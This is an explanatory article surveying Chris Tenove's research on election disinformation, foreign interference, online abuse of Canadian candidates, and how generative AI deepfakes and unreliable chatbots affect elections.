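# Chris Tenove on AI, disinformation and the protection of democratic institutions

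## Who is Chris Tenove, and what did he find about digital attacks on elections?

Chris Tenove is a political scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He studies how digital media affect elections, public debate and human rights. He started out as a journalist, and Beers (2021), in *‘On an Ugly Trajectory.’ Can We Fix Our Election Culture?*, introduces him as one of the first reporters at The Tyee, a Canadian news site. He completed his doctorate in political science at UBC in 2015, with research that combined international relations and democratic theory, according to the Trudeau Foundation's *Christopher Tenove*. He then held postdoctoral posts at the University of Toronto and UBC. He now teaches at UBC's School of Public Policy and Global Affairs and helps run its Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions (CSDI). He is the centre's assistant director according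 to the CSDI page *Chris Tenove*, but its deputy director according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page, also titled *Chris Tenove*.

The Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions (CSDI) dates from 2004. Its staff research democratic institutions, train students and advise on policy. By its own account, they have concentrated on two policy areas since the historian Heidi Tworek became director in 2022: platforms and media, and health. Tenove served as interim director in 2023–2024. He has co-written nearly all his empirical work, most often with Tworek. Besides the election studies, his publications include work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request), online violence against women in politics, and the abuse of health communicators during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Climate Disinformation and Obstructionism Research Cluster's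 *Chris Tenove*.

The terms disinformation and misinformation recur throughout Tenove's work. Disinformation is false or deceptive communication that someone spreads intentionally to advance a political or economic aim. Misinformation is false communication that is not intended to cause harm, such as an honest error. The same story can be both if a paid operator invents it and thousands of people who believe it pass it on. Tenove's early writing uses the terms loosely. In 2018, he and his co-authors distinguished them by intent, but they put the whole subject under the heading "digital misinformation" and wrote in one place of "intentional misinformation" for profit.

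### Foreign interference: the 2018 report

*Digital Threats to Democratic Elections* (Tenove, Buffie and colleagues, 2018) reviewed what researchers knew about digital attacks on elections, a subject made urgent by Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Tenove was the lead author, with Jordan Buffie, Spencer McKay and David Moscrop. They finished the report in November 2017, and CSDI published it in January 2018.

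They collected no new data. They took their framework from computer security, where analysts build a "threat model" by asking what in a system most needs protection, what an adversary could do to it, who the adversaries are, where the system is weak and which defences matter most. To answer those questions they used critical interpretive synthesis, a form of literature review for subjects too new to have settled concepts or comparable measurements. Reviewers using this method build a single argument from different kinds of evidence rather than adding up findings. A first search in May 2017 found very little peer-reviewed work on election hacking or social media propaganda, so they had to rely heavily on government reports, working papers and investigative journalism. Those sources cover what attackers did much better than what effects the attacks had, and so does the report.

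Drawing on the work of the democratic theorist Mark Warren, who also supervised the project, they argue that elections have to serve three functions, all of which need protection. Participation covers voting, standing for office, and speaking in public debate without threats. Public deliberation is the exchange of views and reasons through which citizens reach informed collective decisions. Institutional action is the work of electoral commissions, parties and watchdog groups in running a vote and enforcing its rules. (Tenove later reworked the list into self-determination, accountable representation and public deliberation.) An attack can damage any of the three functions without changing the result of the election. In their view, foreign attackers do a further wrong, because outsiders are trying to impose rules and rulers on citizens who should choose their own. They do not object to foreigners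 who simply comment on an election, and allow that such comment may improve the debate.

The report sorts the attacks into four techniques, which attackers often combine.

Hacking means gaining access to, or control of, devices, servers or accounts, most commonly by tricking someone into giving up a password or installing malicious software. Tenove and his co-authors' main example is the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party. Hackers took data from seven of its key members, and first DCLeaks and then WikiLeaks released nearly 20,000 emails shortly before the July 2016 convention that nominated Hillary Clinton. Most security analysts and US intelligence agencies linked the leak to Russian intelligence. Tenove and his co-authors call this a "strategic hack" rather than whistleblowing because the leaker times and frames the release to gain an advantage.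 Leaked files are also unusually credible because they weren't written for the public, and some attackers exploit that by mixing in forged documents.

Disinformation campaigns use bots (programs that post automatically) and "sockpuppets" (fake accounts that people operate) to make a false message look popular or trustworthy. In the 2017 French presidential election, hundreds of accounts, many of them active in the US campaign a year earlier, spread false and defamatory claims, mostly about Emmanuel Macron. Two days before the final vote, they promoted documents hacked from his campaign. The effort largely failed. Most of the people who engaged with the bots were foreigners or already on the extreme right, French news outlets showed restraint, and the electoral commission warned that publishing the documents could lead to prosecution. The authors could not tell which of these factors mattered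 most.

Micro-targeted manipulation requires detailed data about a population, a way to pick out the people worth reaching, and messages that play on their particular fears or gaps in knowledge. Because only the targets see the message, nobody else can rebut it. Russian actors bought at least 3,000 such advertisements on Facebook around the 2016 election. Facebook estimated that about 10 million people saw them, and that these and other posts by Russia-linked accounts reached 126 million. The same campaign is believed to have organised rival demonstrations in Houston, for and against Muslims in the United States. The authors were more sceptical of Cambridge Analytica, the firm that said it could target American voters by personality, and noted significant doubts about whether it had done so or had any effect.

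Finally, trolling is disruptive or threatening behaviour meant to dominate a conversation instead of taking part in it. It includes death and rape threats, demeaning memes, and "doxxing" (publishing someone's private details so others will harass them). In the 2017 German federal election, trolls spread hateful memes and falsehoods to support the far-right party Alternative for Germany. Some of this material was produced in Russia and the United States.

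None of this works equally well everywhere, and the authors trace the difference to five weaknesses:

- citizens who cannot easily judge online sources, and whose personal data is poorly protected;
- polarised politics and media, which give people a motive to believe the worst of opponents;
- social media platforms built to reward attention over accuracy;
- election laws that predate social media, and agencies without the means to enforce them;
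- international law that barely addresses interference of this kind.

Domestic politicians and media outlets make the first two worse when they repeat what foreign accounts post. The authors feared a vicious circle in which each attack deepens distrust and so makes the next attack easier.

They recommend digital literacy training, changes to platform design, updated election and criminal law, and new international rules, but acknowledge that none of these had been shown to work. One experiment they cite found that when Facebook labelled some articles as disputed, readers could see the unlabelled ones as more credible. Tenove made more specific recommendations for Canada in an article he wrote alone about the report for the magazine Policy Options. He called for new election rules in time for the 2019 federal vote, a quick procedure for telling the public about foreign operations, and better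 access for researchers to the platforms' data.

Tenove and his co-authors acknowledge that they found no conclusive case in which foreign digital interference had changed who won an election. The figure of 126 million measures the reach of Russian posts, not how many readers changed their minds. Research on ordinary campaign advertising suggests that it very rarely changes whom people vote for, though it may do more to raise or depress turnout, and nobody yet knew whether micro-targeting had a stronger effect. Tenove replied in Policy Options that proof might still come, since it is very hard to separate the effect of one covert operation from everything else in a campaign, and that the harm to the democratic process was clear in any case.

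The second half of that reply is stronger for some harms than for others. Hackers' break-ins to electoral systems are well documented. The claim that harassment drives people out of public life is supported at least by the testimony of those who left: Kim Weaver gave up a congressional race in Iowa partly because of online death threats, and the journalist Jessikka Aro interviewed people who had stopped commenting on Russia online for fear of trolls. The evidence presented for damage to public deliberation mostly showed what circulated rather than what effect it had. Canada also did not see an attack on the American scale in its most recent federal election. In *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found no evidence of material covert foreign interference, although it judged that both the United States and China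 had affected the information environment.

### Abuse of candidates in the 2019 federal election

Researchers could most easily study the effects of trolling at first hand, because its targets can describe them. In *Trolled on the Campaign Trail*, Tenove and Tworek (2020) studied trolling in Canada's 2019 federal election. They counted over one million tweets sent to candidates between mid-August and 31 October, and interviewed 20 candidates and 11 campaign staff from four national parties. They later interviewed 12 more people who had faced extensive abuse in federal, provincial or municipal politics. They chose Twitter because it was the only platform that gave researchers broad access to the comments candidates received. Most interviewees thought Facebook was as bad or worse.

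The researchers use "incivility" for communication designed to shut down, intimidate or silence people, often by showing disrespect for them or their group. They admit the label is political. People in power have long called protest uncivil in order to ignore it, and some angry speech is justified. Their coders therefore counted criticism of a candidate, party or policy as neutral unless it was dismissive or insulting. The team sorted more than 3,300 tweets by hand and used them to train a machine learning model, which classified the rest.

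| Class | What it covers | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| High negativity | Hateful language about social groups, threats, unsubstantiated accusations of moral or criminal wrongdoing | 1% |
| Medium negativity | Insults, offensive remarks, negative stereotypes of groups | 15% |
| Low negativity | Dismissive or mildly disrespectful remarks with no reasoned criticism of policy | 24% |
| Neutral | Includes civil criticism | 38% |
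| Positive | Positive remarks | 7% |
| Unclear | No text to interpret, often only links or symbols | 11% |

So about 40% of the tweets were uncivil. The authors call the top two classes "abusive", and these made up 16% of the tweets. Those classes also include false claims about politicians, so the 16% measures neither insults alone nor falsehoods alone.

The figures are best read as approximate. The published shares add up to only 96%, and rounding doesn't explain the whole gap. An earlier summary of the same project, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Report Highlights*, put low negativity at 27% and medium at 13%, which would make the abusive share 14%. Tenove and Tworek warned that a model misses nuances a person would catch, but they were confident in the broad patterns.

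The clearest of those patterns is how unevenly the abuse was distributed. Ten people received 75% of the negative tweets, and the other 680 candidates shared the remaining quarter. Justin Trudeau, the prime minister, received 125,031, while the candidate in tenth place received 4,445, the one in hundredth place 242, and the one in five-hundredth place 11, or about one a week. Five of the top six were leaders of national parties, and the other was Catherine McKenna, a Liberal cabinet minister. The five leaders drew 60% of all negative comments, so no single party was the target. The 40% figure covers all the messages, most of which went to a handful of famous people. Carol Clemenhagen, a first-time Conservative candidate who ran against McKenna in Ottawa Centre, saw only a few negative messages a week, while McKenna faced huge volumes.

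Women did not receive a higher proportion of uncivil or abusive tweets than men. Candidates from visible minorities seemed to receive slightly more abuse than white candidates, but the difference was not statistically robust. There were too few Indigenous, Jewish or LGBTQ candidates to compare, and the study could not test whether abuse is worse for people who belong to several of these groups at once. Other Canadian research that Tenove and Tworek cite found that women in general received somewhat less incivility than men, but women who were premiers or cabinet ministers received more than their male colleagues.

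This kind of count treats insults as much the same. *Gendered and Racialized Online Incivility in Four Dimensions*, a later chapter based on 969,308 tweets from the same election, separates how often incivility occurs from its form, its targets and its connection with discrimination offline. Women and racialised candidates faced more misogynist and racist content, even where the overall volume of incivility was no higher. Some of that content also went to the accounts of prominent white or male candidates, apparently because more people would see it there.

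No later count by Tenove and Tworek shows whether the problem has grown. The Samara Centre for Democracy, a Canadian research group, analysed tweets to candidates in the 2021 federal election and found one in six "likely to be toxic", as The Hill Times' *‘Prevailing sense that toxicity is continuing to rise’* reported. That is close to the 16% for 2019, but Samara used its own method to measure toxicity, so the match may be a coincidence.

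### What candidates and staff described

The interviews show why even a small number of messages can matter. Over half of the interviewees (56%) had been threatened at some point in their political careers, online, by phone or in person, and 26% had been threatened online during the 2019 campaign. The researchers caution that their sample may not represent candidates in general, and 12 people were added later because they had suffered a lot of abuse. The percentages show that threats are a familiar part of the job for many, but they don't measure how common threats are among all the candidates who ran.

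Interviewees described fear and exhaustion among candidates and also among their staff, who usually read the messages first. Jenny Kwan, a New Democratic MP from Vancouver, had a panic button installed in her constituency office. A first-time candidate said that if you meet a homophobe while canvassing, you can walk away and not go back to that door, but an abusive message may arrive while you are making dinner or lying in bed.

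Dealing with abuse also took time. One campaign manager hid comments from bed at night and started again in the morning before putting in his contact lenses. One high-profile incumbent's team stopped announcing her public appearances more than 24 hours ahead. Another manager, who had worked at all three levels of government, now tells candidates to "use social media like a billboard—put something up and walk away". Some politicians avoided feminism, gun regulation or environmental policy because those subjects drew attacks. These accounts are probably the study's best evidence of harm to democratic debate, because the people involved describe what they stopped doing and why. However, the accounts are self-reported, and some interviewees said the abuse had made them more determined to stay.

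For women and minority candidates, the content of the messages mattered more than their number. Fourteen of the 18 women interviewed, or staff speaking for them, reported seriously negative comments aimed at their gender, many about their bodies or appearance. (Tworek has since warned a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that deepfakes make such harassment easier.) An insult hurts more when someone has faced the same hostility in person. McKenna was also abused offline when someone defaced her constituency office with a misogynist slur shortly after the election.

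Tenove and Tworek did not trace the accounts that sent the messages, which limits how far their study can support the 2018 report. Candidates mostly blamed a small minority of highly partisan supporters of rival parties, and in a few cases they identified rival candidates or their staff. Many also blamed "bots", but they used the word for anonymous and fake-name accounts as well as automated ones, and Tenove and Tworek doubted that anyone could reliably tell these apart. The study therefore provides good evidence that trolling burdens campaigns, but no evidence that a foreign state was behind it in 2019.

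Tenove, Tworek and colleagues (2023) used the same 31 interviews in *Damage Control*, a journal article on how campaigns cope. They found that campaign teams consider how nasty a message is, how often such messages come, who seems to be sending them and whom they target. Teams then ignore, monitor, reply to or block the sender. Ignoring was the most common choice, partly because a reply can draw more attention to an insult. Blocking troubled many teams because it may shut out a constituent who is entitled to hold the politician to account, but leaving hateful comments up may drive other people out of the discussion. One Indigenous candidate who claimed to have a thick skin still removed comments that might make others feel unsafe.

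Most teams made these decisions as they went along. Some spent hours hiding Facebook comments by hand because they did not know the platform could filter chosen words automatically. Tenove and Tworek therefore advise candidates to plan for abuse before the campaign starts and to publish the rules under which they will delete comments or block people. They say parties should train their candidates, lend staff to those under attack and set standards for how their own people behave online. They also want clearer laws on threats, defamation and hate speech, and they want platforms to be more open about the abuse they host.

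## In what sense does disinformation threaten democracy?

Candidates could tell Tenove and Tworek how online abuse had harmed their campaigns. It is much harder to say how disinformation harms a democracy, although many people are sure the harm is serious. The US senator Chuck Schumer called Russian interference in the 2016 election "an attack on democracy itself", and in one European survey 83% of people thought fake news threatened democracy. In *Protecting Democracy from Disinformation*, Tenove (2020) complained that neither policymakers nor scholars had made clear what such claims meant.

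He says the vagueness matters for two reasons. Researchers who study different things, such as voters' preferences, trust in the media or the fairness of the vote, can seem to contradict each other when they don't. And governments with different ideas of the danger can justify very different policies as protecting democracy.

To find out what governments were trying to protect, Tenove gathered more than 100 sources, including policy documents, government studies, think tank reports and news articles. They covered the European Union and ten democracies: Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. He chose countries with different media systems because he expected their policies to vary more. He then went back and forth between the documents and democratic theory until he had categories that fit both.

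Most of the theory comes from Mark Warren, whose work also informed the three functions in the 2018 report. In Warren's terms, a democratic system includes people in decisions that affect them, lets them form collective aims, and makes collective decisions. Theorists call this approach "systemic" because elections, parliaments, newspapers and protest movements can each contribute, so no single institution has to do everything.

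Tenove concluded that policymakers were defending three goods: self-determination, accountable representation and public deliberation. The list is his interpretation of what they "explicitly or implicitly" claimed. He does not rank the goods, which overlap and do not match Warren's functions one for one. Protecting each good tends to fall to a different part of government, which uses different tools and can go wrong in different ways.

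### Self-determination and the security agencies

Self-determination is a people's ability to rule itself without domination by outsiders or a domestic elite. Disinformation can damage it by preventing a people from carrying out the rules it has made, for example when someone fabricates orders from public officials. Disinformation can also interfere with the rights through which citizens make those rules, for example when someone spreads false news of a natural disaster on voting day.

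As in the 2018 report, Tenove does not treat foreign influence as wrong in itself. One country's decisions can have serious consequences in another, and some of the theorists he draws on believe that the people affected should have a say in those decisions.

International law offers little protection against disinformation. A cyberattack that disables critical state systems may justify retaliation in self-defence under the United Nations Charter. But disinformation works on beliefs and emotions, where cause and motive are hard to prove, and states have regularly tried to influence each other's elections without provoking such retaliation. So governments have relied mainly on their own security agencies. During the 2018 midterm elections, for instance, the US military temporarily cut off internet access for the Russian firm behind the 2016 disinformation campaigns.

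Tenove thinks a Canadian policy is more promising. Canada set up a non-partisan panel that receives intelligence briefings during election campaigns and decides whether to warn the public about interference. If the governing party issued the warning itself, voters could reasonably suspect it of trying to help its own candidates, and they might suspect the security agencies too.

Tenove accepts that it often makes sense to treat disinformation as a security threat. Foreign governments can put enormous resources into a campaign, and only security agencies have the mix of intercepted communications and human sources needed to uncover covert campaigns. However, these agencies work in secret and usually face weaker oversight than other parts of government. Once they have a role in domestic debate, they or the governing party may gain too much influence over it. Security officials may also mistake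 ordinary argument for an attack, and treat a partly false claim as a security weakness to fix when a journalist would correct it or an opponent would answer it.

Taiwan shows that this can happen in a democracy under real pressure from abroad. Before its 2020 election, it passed an Anti-Infiltration Act aimed at Chinese interference. The government also pressed the broadcasting regulator to crack down on domestic news outlets for false and biased reports that might help China. The regulator's former head, who reportedly resigned over the crackdown, warned that Taiwan could lose its open society by fighting disinformation this way.

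In the author's version of the article, but not the journal's, Tenove adds that officials who look for foreignness may wrongly single out citizens whose views or language differ from the majority's. He compares this danger to an overactive immune response. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) argues that governments may also be using military and foreign policy tools on problems that began at home, and that an exaggerated fear of foreigners may itself weaken trust in institutions.

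### Accountable representation and election law

Accountable representation is citizens' ability to choose representatives and hold them to account through fair elections. Elections are a means to it but don't guarantee it, since authoritarian governments hold them too. They work only if candidates compete fairly, every citizen has a chance to vote, and voters can learn about the candidates.

Disinformation can damage each of these. In 2016, Russian-backed accounts gave some groups of Americans false information about how to vote. In France the following year, false stories about Emmanuel Macron threatened fair competition. Fake accounts can also hide who is paying for a campaign, which lets foreign or domestic actors get around spending rules.

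Tenove's strongest example of a response is the French law of 2018. Older French laws punished the person who made or spread a false claim, so they were little use when that person was unknown. The new law lets a judge order platforms or internet providers to remove the claim. It also makes platforms disclose who paid to promote messages during a campaign, and lets the broadcasting regulator suspend foreign-influenced channels that spread falsehoods likely to undermine an election.

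The main danger is that officials will decide what candidates and voters may say about each other. Tenove thinks governments can ban false instructions about voting without much controversy, but that regulating claims about candidates and issues is far more contentious. He judged that the French law appeared to have adequate legal safeguards but that Italy's policy of the same year did not. It let the Postal Police decide whether online claims were false or biased and recommend court action. Journalists' organisations and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression objected, and Tenove calls the policy a failure.

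### Public deliberation and media regulation

In Tenove's account, a system can deliberate reasonably well without every citizen reasoning as carefully as a judge, if courts and parliaments reason carefully and have to answer to the much messier public discussion outside them. Taken as a whole, that discussion needs reliable information, respect for the people involved, and a chance for the people affected by a decision to take part.

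Disinformation can cause many kinds of harm besides mistaken belief. Russian-backed actors spread conspiracy theories about vaccines and climate change and also attacked the institutions that could have corrected those theories. Disinformation can make people despise a candidate or a minority group. Automated accounts can flood a discussion until other participants cannot be heard, which would be harmful even if the posts contained nothing false.

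Governments have mostly responded with rules for social media companies. Germany's 2017 law, NetzDG, required large platforms to act quickly on posts that were probably illegal under existing German law or face fines of up to 50 million euros. It covered defamation and some false claims that amount to hate speech, such as Holocaust denial, though it did not mention disinformation. Critics feared that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe. When Tenove wrote, there was little evidence of this, though he thought the question needed more research.

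More broadly, he worries that rules like these can give governments undue control over what citizens say, or make companies the judges of speech without giving users a proper right of appeal. Badly designed rules can even increase disinformation. He cites a US bill, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, that would have stripped platforms of their legal protection for users' posts unless a regulator certified the platforms as politically unbiased. Companies might then have stopped removing false or abusive posts for fear of looking biased.

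### How the diagnosis changes the remedy

To see how these distinctions are useful, suppose a foreign government secretly buys Facebook advertisements in the name of a made-up neighbourhood association. The advertisements tell residents of one city district that flooding has delayed the vote by a day.

When disinformation threatens self-determination, it matters who paid for it. Intelligence agencies need to trace the money, and someone independent of the governing party needs to decide whether to tell the public.

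The urgent threat to accountable representation is that residents may miss the vote, whether a foreign ministry or a local candidate's relative placed the advertisements. The election agency needs to publish the right date and get the advertisements removed within hours. It can investigate the spending later, since the election would be over if it waited for proof of who was behind the advertisements.

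The damage to public deliberation is slower and less certain. Residents who were fooled once may doubt the next official notice, and removing the advertisements won't fix that. Rules on fake accounts and advertising transparency might make the next attempt harder and help people recognise trustworthy sources.

If a resident posts the wrong date by mistake, an intelligence agency has no role, but the election agency still has to correct the error. If the advertisements instead claim that officials plan to lose opposition ballots, some citizens may be making the same accusation in good faith, and an order to remove it is much harder to defend. Even if everything in the advertisements is true, the foreign payment may still be illegal.

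### Harm without a changed result

Tenove takes a similar point from David Karpf, who studies digital politics. Karpf observed in 2017 that researchers could believe, without contradiction, both that the Russian advertisements of 2016 were probably too few to swing the election and that buying them was a major attack on the democratic process because it broke election law.

In a 2019 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Karpf explained why he doubted that the persuasion had worked. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a Facebook page called Blacktivist that posed as a Black activist group and collected 360,000 likes, more than the verified Black Lives Matter account. But an unknown share of the page's activity came from the agency's own employees and automated accounts rather than American voters. Ordinary campaigning rarely changes votes either, and Karpf cites a review of field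 experiments whose best estimate of its effect in American general elections was zero. In 2020 a review from the same council still found no solid evidence that Russian social media operations had measurably affected the 2016 election.

Karpf thinks the more serious harm is to politicians' behaviour. Most Americans have never followed politics closely, but politicians have often acted as if voters were watching and would punish a lie. If politicians come to believe voters are easily duped, they have less reason to be honest. Exaggerated stories about brilliant propagandists encourage that belief. This argument is plausible, but an effect on politicians' incentives would be harder to test than an effect on votes.

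### Tactics and effects in McKay and Tenove's account

McKay and Tenove (2020), in *Disinformation as a Threat to Deliberative Democracy*, also warn against judging disinformation only by election results, partly because many campaigns have other aims. They develop the part of the argument about deliberation, and distinguish attackers' actions from the effects those actions may have on the whole system.

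| What deliberation needs | Tactic that attacks it | Possible effect across the system |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and logic | Corrosive falsehoods | Epistemic cynicism: people stop trusting any information and withdraw from discussion |
| Moral respect | Moral denigration of opponents or social groups | Techno-affective polarisation: hostility between political camps that technology helps to intensify |
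| Democratic inclusion | Unjustified inclusion: people with no right to take part join in, often under false identities | Pervasive inauthenticity: so much is fake that people doubt who and what is real |

The evidence for the tactics in the middle column is much better than the evidence for the last column. McKay and Tenove illustrate the tactics with the Russian campaigns around the 2016 election, and other researchers have documented them too. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, an analysis of Twitter data, found that Russian trolls used racial and political identities to infiltrate groups of real users on both the left and the right.

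The effects across the system are hypotheses. McKay and Tenove "propose" that the tactics "might contribute" to them. *Real Fakes*, a work on the epistemology of online misinformation, gives a reasonable account of how the first could happen, in which people who know that fakes are everywhere may become reluctant to believe anything they see online. But people can lose trust in the news for many other reasons, including what politicians say about it. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to separate the effect of disinformation from those causes.

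McKay and Tenove think governments should deal with the weaknesses in social media that people running disinformation operations exploit, as well as with the operations themselves. Those weaknesses would remain after any one operation ended. Exposing and punishing the people responsible might be enough if the damage came only from particular Russian operations.

### "Fake news", foreigners and false belief

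These arguments explain why Tenove is careful about vocabulary. He avoids the term "fake news", partly because it is inaccurate. Much misleading content does not look like news. It may be manipulated images, half-truths or real statements from fake accounts. Claire Wardle, whose definitions of disinformation and misinformation he uses, came to the same view. In *Misunderstanding Misinformation* (2023), she recalls that most of the material was genuine but used out of context. She also has reservations about the replacement terms.

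Politicians, most famously Donald Trump, also used the phrase to dismiss reporting they disliked, so a term meant to warn people about false stories helped to discredit true ones. In *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism for Misinformation Research*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2025) count both misinformation and such accusations among the pressures on the media, science and the courts.

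The early story about foreign attackers was also misleading about who spread disinformation. In 2020, Tenove cited several studies showing that American candidates, journalists and citizens had played major roles in spreading it in 2016, often for partisan reasons. A later paper, *Disinformation and Regime Survival*, also identifies domestic actors as the main sources, specifically anti-pluralist parties and governments trying to stay in power. It gives the example of Poland, where public broadcasters amplified the previous government's attacks on migrants until 2023. After the British riots of 2024, an analyst at the defence think tank RUSI found that most of the content exploiting them was domestic and that "the Kremlin simply lent a helpful megaphone". The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation quotes that finding in *Disinformation v Emotional Manipulation* (2026).

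The security agencies are therefore poorly placed to deal with much of the problem, and a government may not want to. Tenove noted that the United States, the target of the best-known campaigns, had passed no significant regulation, and that President Trump had not backed measures against tactics that arguably helped him win. Tenove still considers foreign operations important, and he later wrote about the threat they pose in a *Summary Report* for Canada's Foreign Interference Commission.

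The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation gives false belief less weight than Tenove does, concluding that emotion, rather than information or disinformation, was what really mattered in such cases. Tenove treats contempt and exclusion as harms in their own right, but he also counts false claims as a harm.

He does not reject the word "misinformation" either, and his 2020 article keeps it as the counterpart of disinformation. Other scholars criticise the concept more directly. Hodel and West (2025), in *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects*, argue that it is too narrow for the problems people blame on it, since polarisation and distrust can arise without it. They propose studying disagreement instead. *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reviews challenges to how researchers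 define misinformation, how common they think it is and what they believe it causes. Tenove's emphasis on several kinds of harm fits well with some of this criticism, but he makes a different argument.

### Should the speaker's intent decide?

Tenove acknowledges that his framework does not produce clear policy recommendations. He ends by asking when measures against disinformation might harm democracy more than the disinformation itself. Kovic and Rauchfleisch address that question in *The ethics of fighting disinformation* (2023) with a framework for weighing an intervention's benefits against the damage it may do to deliberation.

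In *Muting the Liars*, the political theorist Yi-Hsuan Huang (2026) offers a more direct test for when the state may restrict speech, starting from the speaker's intent. Democracies protect mistaken opinions because citizens have an equal right to describe the world as they see it. A deliberate lie does not express the speaker's view, so this right does not protect it. Huang also separates disinformation from "toxic persuasion", the exaggeration and selective evidence common in politics. A persuader will usually answer questions or offer some evidence when challenged, while someone spreading disinformation makes baseless claims, refuses to justify them and tells people to ignore other sources.

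Because a speaker's intent can't be observed directly, Huang would let regulators or platforms remove material quickly only when the manipulation is obvious, as with a doctored image or a network of fake accounts. Other cases would need a slower examination of how the speaker behaved, probably limited to prominent accounts or widely seen posts. People who shared a falsehood innocently would face no penalty.

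This protects citizens who are honestly wrong in a way that Tenove's three goods do not. If a false belief harms deliberation, it does about as much harm whether the speaker is a liar or a sincere believer, and a government could use that harm to justify silencing both. Tenove would object that this gives the government too much power, but he has no rule about which speech must stay up.

Intent to deceive explains less well what is wrong with spreading a false voting date. A resident who sincerely repeats the date can cause a neighbour to miss the vote, just as the foreign advertiser can. Huang allows restrictions on some sincere falsehoods for reasons of public health or national security, but says that these restrictions do some harm to democracy and need a separate justification. Correcting or removing a false voting date has a democratic justification, because it protects the neighbour's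 vote. Intent to deceive also cannot explain what is wrong with a truthful advertisement that a foreign government pays for illegally.

American law makes the harm-based argument difficult to use. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes the law for accepting some limits on speech to repair private harms, such as damage to a reputation, but not to prevent harm to the mechanisms of democratic accountability.

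Huang's test is better for deciding whether a particular post deserves protection, while Tenove's framework is better for deciding which institution should respond and for judging what else it might do with the power. Huang leaves open whether a public regulator or a private platform should remove posts. That choice is critical for Tenove, because even a fairly written rule can help a governing party if the party's own officials enforce it during a campaign.

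## How much does generative AI add to the danger?

Tenove worked out his three goods before generative AI was widely available. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two years anyone with a web browser could produce passable articles, pictures and voices on request. Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and some commentators predicted a "year of deepfake elections". (A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, image or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not.)

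In *Harmful Hallucinations*, published in August 2024, a six-person CSDI team led by McKay and Tenove took a calmer view. They concluded that generative AI posed greater risks than benefits to elections, but that the risks were manageable. They argued that AI generally lowers the cost of existing threats rather than creating entirely new ones. They based this on cases from France, India, Slovakia, the United Kingdom and the United States, where almost every use they expected in the near term extended an older way of misleading or manipulating people.

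Lower costs still matter, because they let more people attack more often. Canada's electronic intelligence agency, Communications Security Establishment Canada, reports in *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) that a few seconds of audio or video are now enough to make a convincing deepfake. The agency counted 102 reported cases in which hostile actors used generative AI to target elections in 2023 and 2024, affecting 41 of 151 elections. In its previous assessment, which covered 2021 to 2023, it had found one case. Some of the increase may come from people looking harder for AI, but the agency thinks its count is too low because many fakes go unnoticed.

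McKay and Tenove's team also considered AI's potential benefits. It could inform citizens, support deliberation and improve representation, but they found little evidence that it had done so. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), covers 215 incidents from 50 countries. According to the Oman Observer's *AI is starting to wear down democracy*, candidates used AI for their own campaigns in a quarter of the cases, for example to translate speeches into local dialects, while AI had a harmful role in 69%. These figures count uses, so they don't show whether any voters became better informed. Tenove's explanation for the imbalance is that it is harder to help citizens talk to each other than to pump out toxic content.

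The team sorted the harmful uses into deception, harassment and pollution of the information environment.

### Deception in New Hampshire and Slovakia

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary and to wait for the November election. A report for the Munich Security Conference put the number of voters called at up to 25,000. False voting instructions predate generative AI, but the cloned voice made these seem to come from the president.

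A fake recording appeared days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, a liberal party, seemed to be discussing with a journalist how to rig the vote. It spread during the legal silence period before polling, when parties and news outlets had little freedom to answer it. Progressive Slovakia lost, and some observers called this the first election swung by a deepfake. *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in a Harvard journal, disputes that account and emphasises other conditions that had already made Slovak voters susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation. Nobody has measured how many votes the recording changed, if any.

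McKay and Tenove's team regard fake recordings of supposedly private remarks as especially dangerous when they appear just before voting day. Such a recording can't be checked against a public event, and a correction that takes two days may arrive after the polls close.

Tenove drew a different lesson from the two cases in an interview with UBC's School of Public Policy and Global Affairs, *Protecting elections in the age of generative AI*. In New Hampshire, investigators quickly found the person responsible, and regulators imposed fines. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted the political consultant behind the calls. In Slovakia, nobody knew who had made the recording, so nobody was held accountable. Tenove thought the Slovak outcome was more typical. The intelligence agency's figures roughly support this view. The agency could not credibly attribute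 about 49% of the AI-enabled activity it observed. It linked 19% to Russia, 17% to domestic actors and 11% to China.

### Sexualised images of candidates

Before the 2024 British election, journalists found a website with sexually explicit fake images of women in politics. The Canadian intelligence agency puts the total at 400 pictures of more than 30 prominent women. Some were made with ordinary photo editing. People could already make such images before AI, but AI lets someone with no skill make them in large numbers from public photographs.

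A picture like this can harm its target even if every viewer knows it is fake. The women in the 2019 Canadian candidate study had already described how comments about their bodies affected them, and a realistic image is probably worse. The agency found sexual deepfakes of politicians in at least six of the 151 elections. It thinks most of the people who made them were not trying to influence the vote, though at least once someone probably released them to sabotage a campaign.

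The agency also says that deepfake pornography deters its targets from taking part in democracy. This is the agency's judgement, but it is plausible and fits what candidates have told researchers about other kinds of abuse. To test it, researchers would have to find people who decided not to run.

### Pollution and unreliable chatbots

Pollution means filling the information environment with false or low-quality material. In Policy Options (2024), Jenina Ibañez, McKay and Tenove gave the example of thousands of AI-made TikTok videos that appeared before France's election that year. The worry is that such videos make it harder for voters to find reliable information, even if no single video persuades many people.

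They also counted chatbots that gave voters wrong information in the European Parliament, British and American elections, which caused particular problems for voters with disabilities. These errors are usually unintentional, but a voter who turns up a day late because of a chatbot still can't vote.

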